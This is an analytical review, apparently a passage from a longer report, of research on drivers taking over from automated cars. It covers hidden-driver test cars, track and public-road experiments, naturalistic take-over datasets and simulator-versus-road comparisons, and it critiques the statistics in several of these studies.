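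Forty-nine people rode for 40 minutes in a car they believed was driving itself, while a safety driver in the passenger seat steered it with a joystick hidden behind a low partition. Participants read, wrote e-mails or did whatever else they liked, as Level 3 would allow. After several uneventful laps, the car signalled them to take over, either with the explanation "sensor malfunction" or for no apparent reason. Some minutes later, the car drifted slowly into the oncoming lane without warning.

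Nobody took control in time. Six people acted late but kept the car from leaving its lane completely, and 40 acted too late or not at all. DEKRA does not account for the other three. After a clear request to take over, people had their hands on the wheel in 5.1 seconds on average, although four did not try to take over.

DEKRA calls the response to the drift poor, but a Level 3 driver has no duty to watch for such a drift. A driver reading a book, as the car permits, cannot be expected to notice a slow change of direction. The experiment is better read as a test of the car's design than of its driver, because the person behind the wheel is not a reliable backup if the automation fails without warning.

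The track may also have made the result look worse. An oncoming lane without traffic is not very frightening, so some participants may have noticed the drift but seen no reason to act. DEKRA found that the drift barely affected heart-rate variability, a measure of stress, and concludes that most people had not recognised the danger, though there was less danger to recognise on an empty track.

### When the car swerves correctly

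A driver can also do harm by interfering when the automation is acting correctly. *Do you trust me?* (2023), a study from Virginia Tech and Ford, tested how often this happens. Its 36 participants, aged 30 to 75, first spent about two hours on public roads in a car where a driver in the back seat simulated the automation. The car then made an evasive manoeuvre on a closed track, the Virginia Smart Roads, so the study counts as a track experiment.

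While the participant's car was out of sight, an experimenter placed a cardboard box on the road. The participant's car then followed a lead car towards the box at 45 mph (72 km/h). About 78 metres before the box, either the lead car swerved and the participant's car braked, or the reverse. This revealed the box and kept the cars from colliding. The manoeuvre was firm but well short of an emergency, at about 0.3 g (3 m/s²).

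Of the 34 people with usable video, 11 reached for the steering wheel but only two took over. Both braked two to three seconds after the manoeuvre began and drove safely. In simulator studies, between 16 percent and more than half of drivers had intervened. But those studies used different manoeuvres, some with far smaller gaps to the vehicle ahead, so the lower rate on the track is weak evidence of how the setting affects drivers.

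The researchers infer that most participants trusted the automation, but they did not ask participants whether they did. Participants also knew about the second set of controls, because a researcher had told them that the person in the back could take over if necessary. Those who left the wheel alone may have trusted that person as much as the car.

### A surprise works once

In the assisted-driving experiments, Pipkorn and colleagues got one obstacle event from each half-hour drive. A participant who has encountered a balloon car behind a swerving Volvo will expect another. Nine take-overs per driver, as in Liang and colleagues' simulator experiment, would therefore be impractical on a track if each had to be a surprise.

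Repeating the event on the track saves money but changes what the experiment measures. In the roadwork study, participants already recognized the cones. At the Lausitzring, the first take-over request put participants on their guard before the silent failure, in which the car drifted without warning. They watched the road and the car's controls about 35 percent of the time while all went well, about 44 percent after a request without apparent cause, and 54 percent after the drift. The drivers who missed the drift were therefore more watchful than at the start, and an unsuspecting driver might miss a first failure even more often.

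Researchers try to keep participants unsuspecting with long, uneventful drives and vague explanations. In the take-over experiment, Pipkorn and colleagues told participants that the study was about the user's experience of automated driving, but also that they should be prepared for take-over requests at any time. A closed road is also a hint in itself. In Virginia, the researchers told participants that the laps on the track would let them experience every manoeuvre the system could perform. Anyone who remembered this could have taken the sudden swerve for part of the demonstration.

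This expectation could push results in either direction. Some people will watch the road more closely because they suspect a test, and others will relax because they assume the staff have everything under control. The 21 crashes show that half an hour of smooth driving can lull many people even on a test track. The crash count doesn't show how many of the other 55 drivers were ready for the obstacle because a lone Volvo ahead of them on an otherwise empty road had made them suspicious.

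## How public-road studies are run despite the obstacles

Public roads have other traffic, so participants can't guess the experiment from seeing a lone car ahead. But a mistake there can hurt someone, so researchers rarely stage hazards and mostly study calm take-overs. For these experiments, they need a car that drives itself or appears to. Some hide a human driver in the car, some make an assisted car look more capable than it is, and some use a Level 3 car as sold. Other researchers record people who already drive assisted cars every day.

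### Where the hidden driver sits

Where people sit in a Wizard-of-Oz car determines what researchers can measure. In the Volvo from Gothenburg, the participant sits in the normal driver's seat, and the hidden driver steers from the middle of the back seat. Omozik, Yang and colleagues describe a similar BMW in *How Long Does It Take to Relax?*, with a two-way mirror screening off the back seat. The hidden driver was already inside when participants first saw the car.

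In both cars, the participant drives after a take-over, so researchers can record how well they steer and brake. Other teams leave the real driver at the car's own controls and give the participant a dummy set. *Results of the on-road studies* (Fiorentino, Ahlström and colleagues, 2023), from the European project MEDIATOR, describes a study in Italy that used a right-hand-drive Jeep. A professional drove from the right-hand seat, and the participant sat on the left, where Italian drivers normally sit, behind a wheel and pedals that controlled nothing. Sixteen people tried displays, sounds and vibrations along a 46-kilometre route, and 50 people in Sweden later used the same set-up.

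In the Dutch study, Bazilinskyy and colleagues put the participant in the rear left seat, behind a wall with a television screen. The screen showed live video from a camera on the windscreen. Two small monitors replaced the side mirrors, and a dummy steering wheel turned with the real one. *Designing for Dignity while Driving* (Ma, Gomez and colleagues, 2025) describes two forerunners of such set-ups. One, Marionette, gave participants a steering wheel that did nothing, and the other used a large screen to hide the driver of a people carrier.

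| Car | Real driver | Participant | Who drives after a take-over | People |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Volvo, Gothenburg | Middle of the back seat | Driver's seat | The participant | 30 |
| BMW, near Munich | Back seat, behind a two-way mirror | Driver's seat | The participant | 27 analysed of 41 |
| Jeep, Italy and Sweden | Right front seat | Left front seat, dummy controls | The professional | 16 and 50 |
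| Renault, Netherlands | Driver's seat | Rear left seat, dummy controls | The professional | 8 analysed of 10 |

With dummy controls, researchers can time the press of a button and see where participants look, but they can't find out whether a participant would have kept the car in its lane. A participant who presses the button before they are ready comes to no harm, because the professional driver keeps driving.

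### Four requests in an hour

In the Volvo study on the Gothenburg ring road, each of the 30 participants went on a drive of about an hour. Four times, after five or six minutes of apparent automation, the car issued a take-over request, with no staged hazard following it. Between requests, participants could do whatever they liked, and they were looking at the road when 38 percent of the requests came.

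After 72 percent of the requests, drivers began by looking at the instrument panel. In 5 percent of cases, they switched the automation off without having looked ahead at all. (Pipkorn's thesis gives this as 5 percent of participants, but that would be one and a half people, so it probably means about six of the 120 take-overs.)

Drivers' responses to a takeover request were more closely related to where they were looking when it came than to how many requests they had already received. Those looking at a non-driving task were generally later at every step, from looking up to switching off the automation. However, drivers chose their own activities, so those looking at a phone may also have trusted the automation more, which could explain part of the delay.

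Everyone had switched off the automation within 10 seconds, but attention to the road took 15 seconds to recover. For at least five seconds, drivers as a group were steering by hand while looking at the road less than normal. At 70 km/h, a car covers nearly 100 metres in that time. Because nothing dangerous happened, the study can't show how much this matters, and a driver who glances at the speedometer after taking over may still notice a car braking ahead.

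A simulator experiment had already suggested that drivers' attention recovers slowly, though researchers often cite this as a finding from real traffic. Pipkorn describes the 2014 experiment, in which Merat and colleagues issued takeover requests to drivers who had looked away for 10 seconds or longer. These drivers looked ahead 58 percent of the time between 5 and 10 seconds after the automation switched off, and 80 percent of the time between 15 and 20 seconds. The road study added that attention also recovers slowly in real traffic.

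### How long people take to relax

Omozik and colleagues studied when people stop supervising a car that doesn't need supervision. They recruited 41 members of the public for a drive on a motorway outside Munich, where a BMW "drove itself" at up to 130 km/h. Roadworks and accidents disrupted the route for 14 participants, and the team had to drop them from the sample, a problem that could never arise in a simulator.

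The other 27 had a two-minute introduction and then two automated stretches of about nine minutes each. Between the stretches, they drove by hand through a long construction site. The researchers had told them they did not need to watch the road and could do something else.

The team used the videos to record each participant's longest glance away from the road in every minute. The median was zero during the introduction and peaked at 4 seconds after 11 minutes of automation, with individual values ranging from 1 to 52 seconds. The share of participants sitting loosely rose from 44 percent at first to 93 percent later. The researchers concluded that people become familiar with the automation after about 10 minutes.

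"Relaxed" overstates how these drivers behaved. Their median longest glance was 4 seconds, so half of them still looked up at least every few seconds, even though they supposedly did not need to. Glances also became shorter again after 13 minutes, perhaps because people grew bored with their phones and newspapers.

Participants' own accounts didn't match the videos. In the interview afterwards, they said familiarisation had taken 6 minutes 20 seconds on average. Seventeen had mentioned it spontaneously during the drive, after 11 minutes on average. Neither time was significantly related to when the participant began to sit loosely or look away, so a study that relied on questionnaires would not have measured this change in behaviour.

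Men relaxed earlier than women, but about half of the 19 men and only one of the eight women had experience with driver assistance. The study therefore can't separate the effect of gender from that of experience.

### Examiners who kept watching

The eight Dutch driving assessors behaved differently, although Bazilinskyy and colleagues had told them, too, that they could take their eyes off the road while the automation was on. Apart from a few lapses, such as one man's brief look at his phone, they kept checking the mirrors and the traffic much as a Level 2 driver should. One of them said this was because of his profession. The researchers had also asked participants to think aloud throughout, and describing the traffic makes it hard to become absorbed in a phone.

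Over drives that averaged 73 minutes, the assessors received 54 calm take-over requests and 34 urgent ones. They also took over 43 times without a request, about a third of all their take-overs. Several did so because the car had left a large gap or was going too slowly for the traffic behind, and they did not want to be in other drivers' way. Computer-generated traffic has no real drivers to inconvenience, so a simulator study would probably find fewer take-overs of this kind.

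However, the count of 43 partly reflects differences between the four experimenters, who took turns. Two of them often let an awkward situation develop, such as a growing gap to the car ahead, until the participant stepped in. Another issued calm requests relatively often.

Assessors also wanted to know why the car had issued a request. When they could see no reason, they searched for one, and one assessor wondered what he was doing wrong. Searching takes attention when the driver has little to spare. In a simulator, the reason for the request is usually visible on the road ahead, whereas a real system may reach its limits because of a rule that the driver can't see.

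(A language model, Gemini 3 Pro, sorted the transcripts into themes. The team checked the quotations against the recordings and obtained broadly similar themes from other models.)

### Trust in a machine, or in a person?

Researchers can study trust in automation using a car driven by a person, because trust depends on what participants believe. If they think a computer is steering, their willingness to pick up a newspaper reflects their attitude to computers.

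The bigger problem is that the hidden driver may drive better than a real automated system. Omozik and colleagues told their driver to be safe and defensive, and participants experienced no malfunctions. Their ten-minute figure for getting used to the car therefore applies to a system that drives like a careful professional. A real system may brake late or fail to switch on, and people might take longer to relax with it or never relax at all.

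It's also hard to know whether the deception has worked. The participants near Munich reported high levels of trust and safety, but they might have done so even if they had guessed that a professional driver was sitting behind the mirror.

The Dutch assessors knew about the hidden driver. This would be a serious flaw in a study of trust, but it matters less in a study of what experts do when a red screen appears. Wizard-of-Oz cars generally give better evidence about how people take over control than about how far they would let their attention drift in their own car.

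### An assisted car that looks more capable

BMW found a way to study hands-free driving without a hidden driver. In *Evaluation of simulated Level 2 hands-free driving in real traffic*, Witt, Raisch and colleagues used an ordinary BMW that can keep its lane as long as the driver's hands are on the wheel. They changed the display and made the car switch off its hand sensor when the participant pressed a button, so the car seemed to the participant to be a newer model with hands-free driving.

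A safety driver sat in the passenger seat with a set of driving-school pedals and extra mirrors. Using switches beside the seat, this person could secretly make the hands-free function available, issue a warning or make the car steer out of its lane. BMW originally built the car to give customers an impression of Level 3 automation.

Twenty people drove the car on motorways in Phoenix, Arizona, at about 65 to 70 mph (105 to 113 km/h). Eight were regular users of assisted driving and twelve had never used it. Twice, the safety driver made the car drift towards the hard shoulder, the first time with an urgent warning and the second time without one. The 18 drivers with usable video reacted between 0.4 and 1.4 seconds after the car began to move sideways. Several put a wheel over the line, but none lost control. The safety driver never had to act before the participant did, but sometimes steadied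 the car afterwards because the participant had pulled hard on the wheel.

Drivers reacted faster with the warning. The silent drift always came second, so practice should have helped them react to it, which makes the benefit of the warning more believable. However, the first drift may have taught them to expect a warning, which could have slowed their reaction to the second.

The study is a rare case of researchers staging a silent failure in public traffic. They could do it safely because the safety driver triggered a drift only when no vehicle was near, the shoulder was clear and the participant was attentive. The reaction times from Phoenix are therefore a best case, for a driver who is doing what Level 2 requires. At the Lausitzring, where people could read and write e-mails, nobody corrected a silent drift in time.

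In the interviews, 8 of the 18 drivers, seven of them newcomers, wrongly said the system was responsible for the driving. They had still grabbed the wheel promptly, and Witt and colleagues conclude that people react instinctively to an immediate threat, whoever they think is responsible.

The crashes on the Swedish test track are evidence against such a general claim, because nearly all the drivers who crashed were watching the road and still failed to steer in time. The kind of failure may explain the difference. When a car drifts out of its lane, the driver can see and feel that something has already gone wrong, but a car approaching an obstacle might still brake or steer at the last moment. The Swedish drivers had also driven with nearly faultless assistance for half an hour before the event, compared with ten-minute sections in Phoenix.

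### A Level 3 car from the showroom

In 2023, researchers in Germany were able to study drivers using a real automated car, a Mercedes-Benz EQS with Drive Pilot that the Technical University of Darmstadt had bought. *Acceptance and Trust* (Schwindt-Drews, Storms and colleagues, 2023) reports how 30 first-time users experienced the system. They drove on a 4-kilometre section of the A60 motorway during commuting hours, because the system then worked only at up to 60 km/h with another vehicle in front. Each person watched a two-minute video about the system and then used it about five times, for an average of 3.2 minutes each time.

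Participants filled in questionnaires before and after the drive, with answers from 1 to 7.

| Average rating | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Trust | 4.84 | 6.12 |
| Mistrust | 2.55 | 2.03 |
| Expected usefulness | 4.00 | 6.29 |
| Expected ease of use | 5.57 | 6.29 |
| Confidence in being able to use it | 4.96 | 5.44 |
| Intention to use it | 5.60 | 6.03 |
| Perceived safety (change not significant) | 4.43 | 4.70 |
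| Importance of the eyes in controlling the car | 6.23 | 5.23 |

Schwindt-Drews and colleagues call all the significant effects strong, but the effect sizes they print do not match their own formula, which divides the change by the spread of the answers. They print 1.26 for participants' confidence in using the system, but the formula gives about 0.4, a modest effect. The printed values look like the standard deviations of the changes. The rises in trust and expected usefulness are large however they are calculated.

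It is less clear whether automation caused them, because the study had no comparison group. Spending an hour or so in an expensive new car with a helpful supervisor might have improved participants' opinions of the car even without automation. Most participants also already liked technology.

According to the interviews and the supervisor's notes, all 30 participants felt safe, ten of them only after a while, but nine felt unable to stop monitoring the car. Four said that using the system was as strenuous as driving. Two, by contrast, tried to change their seating position while the car drove, which could have slowed a take-over.

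Participants did not always understand why the system had switched off or would not switch on again. The message "Road section unsuitable" did not specify what was wrong with the road. The Dutch assessors made the same complaint about their simulated system, so the hidden driver seems to have been a fair substitute on this point.

The production EQS also has a Level 2 system, which led to a problem that would not have appeared in a car with only one kind of automation. After using Drive Pilot, some participants let go of the wheel while the Level 2 system was on, and the car had to warn them to hold it again. The researchers could not tell whether these participants trusted the Level 2 system too much or had lost track of which system was active. Bazilinskyy and colleagues cite another road study, by Kim, Novakazi and Karlsson (2025), in which drivers became confused about which system was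 active after leaving Level 3.

The Darmstadt team did not measure take-over times, so researchers can't use its results to check the times measured in simulators and Wizard-of-Oz cars. In 2026, Bazilinskyy and colleagues were still calling for researchers to observe people in production Level 3 cars, outside experiments and over longer periods.

### What changes with use

Many of the Darmstadt participants expected to trust the car more and look away more often with regular use. The studies that follow people beyond their first few minutes suggest they are right. In the study near Munich, participants began their longest glance away from the road about 5 minutes into the first automated stretch but only 2.5 minutes into the second, even though they had driven manually for more than nine minutes in between.

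People also get faster at taking over across several journeys. Bazilinskyy and colleagues cite two 2023 road studies that found this in Wizard-of-Oz cars, one by Dillmann and colleagues and the other by Rydström and colleagues. Simulator studies show a similar gain from the first request to the second, but the road studies make it less likely that people were merely learning to use the simulator.

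However, drivers seem to become less watchful with experience. Sanbonmatsu and colleagues (2024) had newcomers use a Level 2 car extensively on the road. Over time, the drivers reported doing more non-driving tasks and feeling less uncomfortable about not watching the automation closely. This is dangerous at Level 2 because responding quickly to requests doesn't help a driver when the car issues none.

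Six of the seven regular users in Phoenix knew that they were responsible for the driving, which is somewhat reassuring. But they had chosen to keep using assisted driving, and people who misunderstood it or had a bad experience may have stopped using it. To find out how experience affects drivers, researchers have to follow the same people for months, which in practice means recording them in everyday traffic.

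### Recording everyday drives

Researchers need little more than cameras and a link to the car's data to run a naturalistic study. One of the best-known collections, MIT-AVT, has video and location data from 122 participants over 511,000 miles (about 820,000 kilometres). Researchers have used it to study where drivers look when using systems such as Tesla's Autopilot. According to Pipkorn's review of test-track and real-traffic studies, people look at the road less with assisted driving than without it, and their glances away tend to be slightly longer.

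*Driver Takeovers and Longitudinal Responses Analysis from Naturalistic Driving* (November 2026) introduces ADAS-TO, a dataset of 16,446 take-overs by 364 drivers in 99 car models. The recordings come from cars with openpilot, driver-assistance software that can either control the car itself or log what the factory system does. Some are from the researchers' own drives around Tampa, Florida, and others are from volunteers. Each clip runs from 10 seconds before the assistance switches off to 10 seconds after.

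Three-fifths of these take-overs happened because the driver was turning, changing lanes or stopping at a light or sign. The researchers excluded these and the unclear cases, leaving 6,206 in which the car continued along its lane or behind another vehicle. This sorting involves judgement. When team members labelled 325 clips again without seeing the first labels, they agreed on 79 percent.

Without a take-over request, it is hard to say when a take-over begins. In 65.6 percent of the take-overs that involved braking or steering, the driver acted before the assistance switched off, typically by less than a tenth of a second. There was no take-over time in the usual sense, so the researchers looked at how close the cars came to each other.

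The measure was time to collision, the gap to the car ahead divided by the closing speed. In 2,031 cases, the car was still gaining on the one ahead when the assistance switched off. In 78.5 percent of these, the time to collision fell lower in the next five seconds than at any point in the previous five. When drivers braked, the average time to collision was lowest about 1.2 seconds after the assistance switched off.

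The way time to collision is calculated explains much of its fall after drivers take over, so the fall doesn't show that taking over makes matters worse. The time to collision begins to rise only when the car decelerates, relative to the car ahead, by more than *c*²/*s*, where *c* is the closing speed and *s* is the gap. With a 20-metre gap closing at 5 m/s, the time to collision is 4 seconds, and the driver has to brake by 1.25 m/s² more than the car in front before it increases. Until the brakes have built up that much force, the time to collision keeps falling, whoever is in control. The researchers note that they can't tell what would have happened if the assistance had stayed on.

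Causes are generally hard to identify in naturalistic data because drivers decide when to use assistance and when to stop using it, and they tend to base both decisions on the traffic. If hard braking follows take-overs, the driver or the assistance may have been slow, or the car ahead may have stopped abruptly. An experimenter would vary one of these factors and hold the others constant.

To get closer to a cause, the researchers fitted an equation to the way drivers braked after taking over. They used it to calculate how quickly a typical driver would have been closing on the car ahead at each moment before the take-over. They then compared 1,887 approaches, most of which did not end in a take-over within three seconds.

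Drivers were more likely to take over when the assisted car was closing on the vehicle ahead faster than the model driver would have. At a gap of 20 metres, closing 0.2 m/s faster than the model driver was associated with about 20 percent higher odds of a take-over in the next quarter of a second. But including this difference hardly improved the prediction of who would take over. Accuracy rose from 0.756 to 0.765, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The association may also not be causal, since a queue further up the road could both shrink the gap and independently prompt the driver to act.

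ADAS-TO has no camera facing the driver, so researchers can't tell whether someone who reacted late was looking at a phone or was watching the road and expected the car to brake. It contains only take-overs rather than full drives, so they also can't calculate how often take-overs happen per hour. Some drivers contributed far more clips than others, and people who volunteer their recordings to a software community are probably keener on the technology than most.

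The recordings do provide real emergencies that nobody had to stage. The team reviewed 749 take-overs with warning signs such as very hard braking or a very short time to collision. In 323 of them, the car was closing rapidly on a vehicle in its path, and in 82 another vehicle had cut in.

In 97 of the rapid approaches, the vehicle ahead is clearly visible on the video but missing, late or wrong in the logged data. These look like the silent failures that de Winter and colleagues wanted researchers to study. However, the log does not include the factory system's own record of which vehicle it was following, so in some of these cases the car may have detected the vehicle but braked later than the driver wanted.

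## What happens when the same task is run in two settings

Videos of emergencies show what drivers do in real traffic, but no laboratory has a matching set of emergencies to compare them with. Researchers have to run the same task in two settings, and keep everything else the same, to find out how much the setting changes drivers' behaviour. Few have tried this with automated cars, and most attempts have changed something besides the setting.

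### Unhurried take-overs in a simulator and a Tesla

In the Southampton experiment, Eriksson and colleagues frequently prompted drivers to resume control or hand it back to the car. Twelve people drove a Tesla on the M40 and M42 motorways, and 26 others used a fixed-base simulator built around a Jaguar cab. The prompts were the same in both settings, with no hazard and no need to hurry.

| | Simulator | Road |
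|---|---|---|
| Median time to resume control | 4.56 s | 3.08 s |
| Slowest time to resume control | 25.75 s | 15.41 s |
| Median time to hand over control | 4.20 s | 3.18 s |
| Slowest time to hand over control | 23.88 s | 25.16 s |

Drivers resumed control about 1.5 seconds sooner on the road than in the simulator. *A toolbox for automated driving on the STISIM driving simulator* (Eriksson, de Winter and Stanton, 2018), which describes the simulator's software, summarizes the road times as about 30 percent faster.

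The published statistics make the difference look more certain than it is. Eriksson and colleagues say they calculated one median per driver and compared the groups with a rank-sum test. With 26 and 12 medians, that test cannot give a z-score beyond 4.9, even if every road driver is faster than every simulator driver. The published score is 10.4, so the researchers almost certainly entered several hundred individual take-overs as if each came from a different person.

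The two groups also differed in more than the setting:

- **Controls.** Simulator drivers had to press one of two buttons on a touchscreen in the centre console, which probably meant looking for it. Tesla drivers could brake, turn the wheel or push a stalk that they could find by feel.
- **Experience.** Only the road drivers had extra training and experience of driver assistance.
- **Supervision.** A safety driver sat beside the road drivers, and the researchers told them to keep track of whether Autopilot was on.
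- **Timing.** The researchers timed the road take-overs by hand, from a video of the Tesla's display.

The controls and the experience would both make the road group faster. The safety driver could have made people faster by keeping them alert, or slower by reassuring them.

Eriksson and colleagues think the setting accounts for most of the difference, partly because people perceive more risk on a real road. They point to two earlier studies in which drivers operated in-car devices faster on the road than in a simulator, by a similar margin. Those studies make an effect of the setting plausible, but they don't show how much time this touchscreen added. Fitting the simulator with a stalk would have been a fairly cheap way to measure that.

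### How sorting produced a correlation of 0.97

Eriksson and colleagues accept that the simulator lacks absolute validity, since its times were longer. They argue that it has relative validity, mainly because take-over times in the two settings had a correlation of 0.97. (A correlation of 1 means that two sets of numbers rise together along a straight line, 0 means no such relationship, and −1 means that one falls along a straight line as the other rises.)

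To calculate it, they paired each road driver with a simulator driver of the same gender and similar age and driving experience. They randomly discarded times until both members of a pair had the same number. Then they pooled the times for each setting, sorted each pool from shortest to longest and correlated the two sorted lists.

Sorting the simulator times and road times separately breaks the link between each driver's two times. The shortest simulator time is matched with the shortest road time, whoever produced them. Both lists then increase together, so the correlation is guaranteed to be positive and likely to be high.

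An invented example shows how much this matters. Suppose eight people each take over once in a simulator and once on the road:

| | | | | | | | | |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulator (s) | 2 | 3.5 | 4 | 4.5 | 5 | 6 | 8 | 14 |
| Road, sorted (s) | 1.2 | 2.3 | 2.7 | 3 | 3.4 | 4 | 5.5 | 10 |
| Road, reversed (s) | 10 | 5.5 | 4 | 3.4 | 3 | 2.7 | 2.3 | 1.2 |

The simulator times and the sorted road times have a correlation of about 1.00. But if each column is a person and the bottom row shows their true road times, the fastest person in the simulator is the slowest on the road, and the correlation is about −0.73. Anyone who used this simulator to pick out slow drivers would pick the wrong ones. A researcher who sorted both lists first would still report 1.00, because the bottom row contains the same road times in a different order.

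Sorted lists of times can correlate strongly even when their distributions have clearly different shapes. In large samples, sorted times from a symmetrical bell curve and from a lopsided exponential curve have a correlation of about 0.90. The correlation also stays the same if every time in one list changes by the same amount or the same proportion. The road times in the example are roughly a third shorter than the simulator times, and this doesn't lower the correlation.

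The calculation is a valid way to compare the shapes of two distributions. In both settings, most people took a few seconds and a few took far longer. Eriksson and colleagues rightly advise designers to plan for these slow drivers instead of the average one. But the correlation doesn't show that the simulator predicts how a particular driver will behave on the road, or that it would rank two warning designs correctly.

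Leaving the lists unsorted would not have solved the problem, because each pair consisted of two different people. There is little reason to expect two strangers of the same age to take over equally fast, especially as Zhang and colleagues found no consistent effect of age on take-over time. Eriksson and colleagues correlated the pairs' questionnaire scores, apparently without sorting them, and found no significant relationship (the correlation for overall workload was −0.03). A result near zero is what one would expect from strangers, though Eriksson and colleagues suggest that the subjective questionnaires and the small sample were to blame.

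Testing for relative validity in Blaauw's sense requires at least two conditions in each setting, so that researchers can check whether their order stays the same. The Southampton data contain one such pair, resuming control and handing it over. Resuming control took longer than handing it over in the simulator (4.56 against 4.20 seconds) but slightly less time on the road (3.08 against 3.18 seconds). The difference on the road is too small to prove a reversal, but the comparison doesn't support relative validity.

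### A good and a bad display, in a simulator and on a track

Testing two designs in both settings gives much better evidence. Albers (2024) did this with 52 people in a fixed-base simulator and 61 others in a real car on a test track. The simulator showed a copy of the track. The study is part of Albers's doctoral thesis at the Technical University of Munich, *Usability Assessments in User Studies on Human-Machine Interfaces for Conditionally Automated Driving*.

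About half of the drivers in each setting had a display that followed published design guidelines, with warning sounds and flashing lights on the steering wheel. The others had a deliberately worse one, with smaller icons, less suitable colours and no sounds. Each driver made twelve short drives along a straight at about 30 km/h, switching between manual, assisted and automated driving. While the car drove itself, they could do a visual search task on a tablet.

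Two of the drives included a take-over request, one about 20 seconds before the car would start emergency braking and the other about 6 seconds before.

| Average take-over time | Simulator | Track |
|---|---|---|
| 20-second request, good display | 14.5 s | 12.2 s |
| 20-second request, bad display | 15.8 s | 17.5 s |
| 6-second request, good display | 4.9 s | 3.5 s |
| 6-second request, bad display | 6.1 s | 9.1 s |

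Drivers took over sooner with the good display in both settings, so the simulator ranked the designs correctly. But it greatly understated the delay caused by the bad display, which was about 1.2 seconds in the simulator and more than 5 seconds on the track. These averages also exclude five occasions when track drivers with the bad display never took over.

The table also shows that whether drivers were faster in a real car depended on the display. Drivers with the good display were faster on the track, but drivers with the bad display were slower there. These differences largely cancelled out, so the setting had no significant effect when averaged over both displays. An experiment with only the good display would have suggested that take-overs are faster in real cars, as the Southampton one did, and an experiment with only the bad display would have suggested that they are slower.

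Albers suggests that the track was more demanding because the light and weather changed and people or animals were sometimes nearby. Glare may be part of the explanation, since drivers with the bad display had to notice the request by eye, and the simulated weather never changed. Whatever the cause, designers shouldn't assume that a one-second delay in a simulator will be as short in a car.

The questionnaire results were nearly the opposite. On one usability scale from 0 to 100, simulator drivers gave the good display 83 and the bad one 68. Track drivers gave them 81 and 78. The bad display did the most harm on the track, but drivers there rated it only slightly lower than the good one. Albers attributes the generous ratings to enthusiasm for trying new technology in a real car. Some participants had also activated the wrong mode without noticing, so their ratings could not reflect those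 mistakes.

On a second usability questionnaire, average scores were between 77 and 81 in all four groups. The scores matched well between the two settings, but they hardly distinguished a good display from a bad one.

Drivers also understood the system less well on the track. After each drive, Albers asked whether the current mode would have allowed them to write e-mails. Simulator drivers answered correctly nearly every time, while track drivers got between one and two of the twelve answers wrong on average. During assisted driving, when drivers had to keep their hands on the wheel, 2 of the 52 simulator drivers were warned for letting go, compared with 17 of the 61 track drivers. Being in a real car may not have made people more careful because there was little danger at 30 km/h on an empty track. The two hand sensors may also have differed in sensitivity.

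Albers concludes that the simulator has relative but not absolute validity, and recommends refining displays in the simulator before testing them in a car. The take-over times support this advice. But the experiment compared the simulator with a track, not a public road, and had no traffic or obstacles. Also, 27 of the simulator drivers felt at least slightly nauseous from the turns between drives, compared with one driver on the track. The nausea could have affected their driving and their ratings.

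### Which pedal, and how often people look up

In *Driver Behavior in Conditional Automation* (2020), Bourmaud, Barré and colleagues compared 29 people in a simulator with 9 in a Wizard-of-Oz car, which according to Albers was on a test track. Each participant received three take-over requests. They found no difference in reaction time, but when taking over, drivers in the real car used the brake and the steering wheel more often, while those in the simulator used the accelerator more often.

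The lack of a difference in reaction time is weak evidence that the settings match. If people's times have a standard deviation of about 1.5 seconds, a comparison between groups of 29 and 9 people would fail to detect a true difference of one second more than half the time.

The difference in braking is more convincing because Albers found it too. When drivers with the good display received the 6-second request, 24 of 33 on the track took over by braking, compared with 9 of 26 in the simulator. Most of the other simulator drivers pressed a button. With the bad display, about half the drivers braked in each setting.

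Pressing a button returns control to the driver without changing the car's speed, while braking also slows the car and may surprise the driver behind. Two drivers with the same take-over time can therefore leave the car in quite different situations. Researchers who record only take-over times in a simulator would probably miss some of the braking that happens in real cars.

The results of the two experiments differ more on attention. In the hidden-driver car, people interrupted their non-driving task to check the road more often than in the simulator. Albers found little difference between the simulator and the track in where people looked. While the car drove itself, drivers with the good display looked at the tablet 79 percent of the time in the simulator and 76 percent on the track. With the bad display, the figures were 70 and 63 percent.

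Albers also ran an equivalence test, which checks whether a difference is smaller than a chosen limit, here half a standard deviation. The tablet figures passed, but the test also included manual and assisted driving, when hardly anyone in either setting looked at the tablet. This made the test easier to pass.

Drivers in both settings also took similar times to look at the display after a request. But for the 6-second request, Albers could use data from only 11 of the 28 track drivers with the bad display. Many of the others were already looking at the display when the request came, possibly because they had learned that it would not alert them with a sound.

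The results on attention may conflict less than they seem to, since someone can look up more often but more briefly and still spend the same share of time on the tablet. People may also have seen more reason to check on a hidden driver's car than on one moving at 30 km/h along an empty straight. With nine people in the hidden-driver car, the difference could also be due to chance.

### Trust after the simulator

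Researchers can test whether trust carries over from a simulator to a real car by studying the same people in both. In *The first impression counts* (Hartwich, Witzlack and colleagues, 2019), 20 people aged 25 to 45 and 20 aged 65 to 85 took two automated drives in a simulator. Trust and acceptance were slightly positive beforehand, rose after the first drive and then stayed level. The younger group later rode in an automated car on a test track, and neither their trust nor their acceptance fell.

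This suggests that trust gained in a simulator can last through a first ride in a real car. It is weaker evidence that a simulator gives the right level of trust, because everyone had already been in the simulator and their track ratings may partly reflect what they had learned there. To separate the simulator's effect from the real car's, Hartwich and colleagues would have needed another group that rode in the real car first. The older drivers did not take part in the track study, so it is also unclear whether their trust would have lasted.

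The participants in Albers's experiment were new to the system in whichever setting they used. They rated their trust from 1 to 5, and all four groups averaged between 3.4 and 3.7. The settings also passed the equivalence test for trust. But trust did not differ significantly between the good and the bad display in either setting, so this result cannot show whether a simulator would correctly identify the more trusted of two systems.

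Both experiments relied on self-reported trust, which may not match how people behave, as the Wizard-of-Oz drives near Munich showed. If drivers check the road more often in a real car, as Bourmaud and colleagues found, they may be more cautious there even when they give the same trust rating.

### Professional drivers rate a steering system

Carmakers want to know whether simulators can replace some of their test drives. In *Assessing the Effectiveness of a Dynamic Driving Simulator for ADAS Development* (2025), a study led from TU Wien in Vienna, Wei, Becker and colleagues had 22 professional drivers test two steering systems in a real car on a proving ground and then in a large moving-base simulator. One system steers the car back when it is about to leave its lane, and the other keeps it in the middle of the lane. The simulator ran the same control software as the car.

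This design has two advantages over the Southampton one. The same people took part in both settings, and the engineers made the systems being compared as similar as they could. Drivers rated how each system interacted with them, how safe it felt and how well it performed. None of the six overall ratings differed significantly between the car and the simulator.

Three of the more detailed ratings did differ. In the simulator, the lane-departure system felt weaker and was easier to override, and the lane-keeping system seemed more consistent. Several drivers complained that the real car behaved differently on the left and right sides of the lane. Wei and colleagues suspect that the real road sloped sideways, unlike the simulated one. If so, leaving out the slope made the system look better in the simulator.

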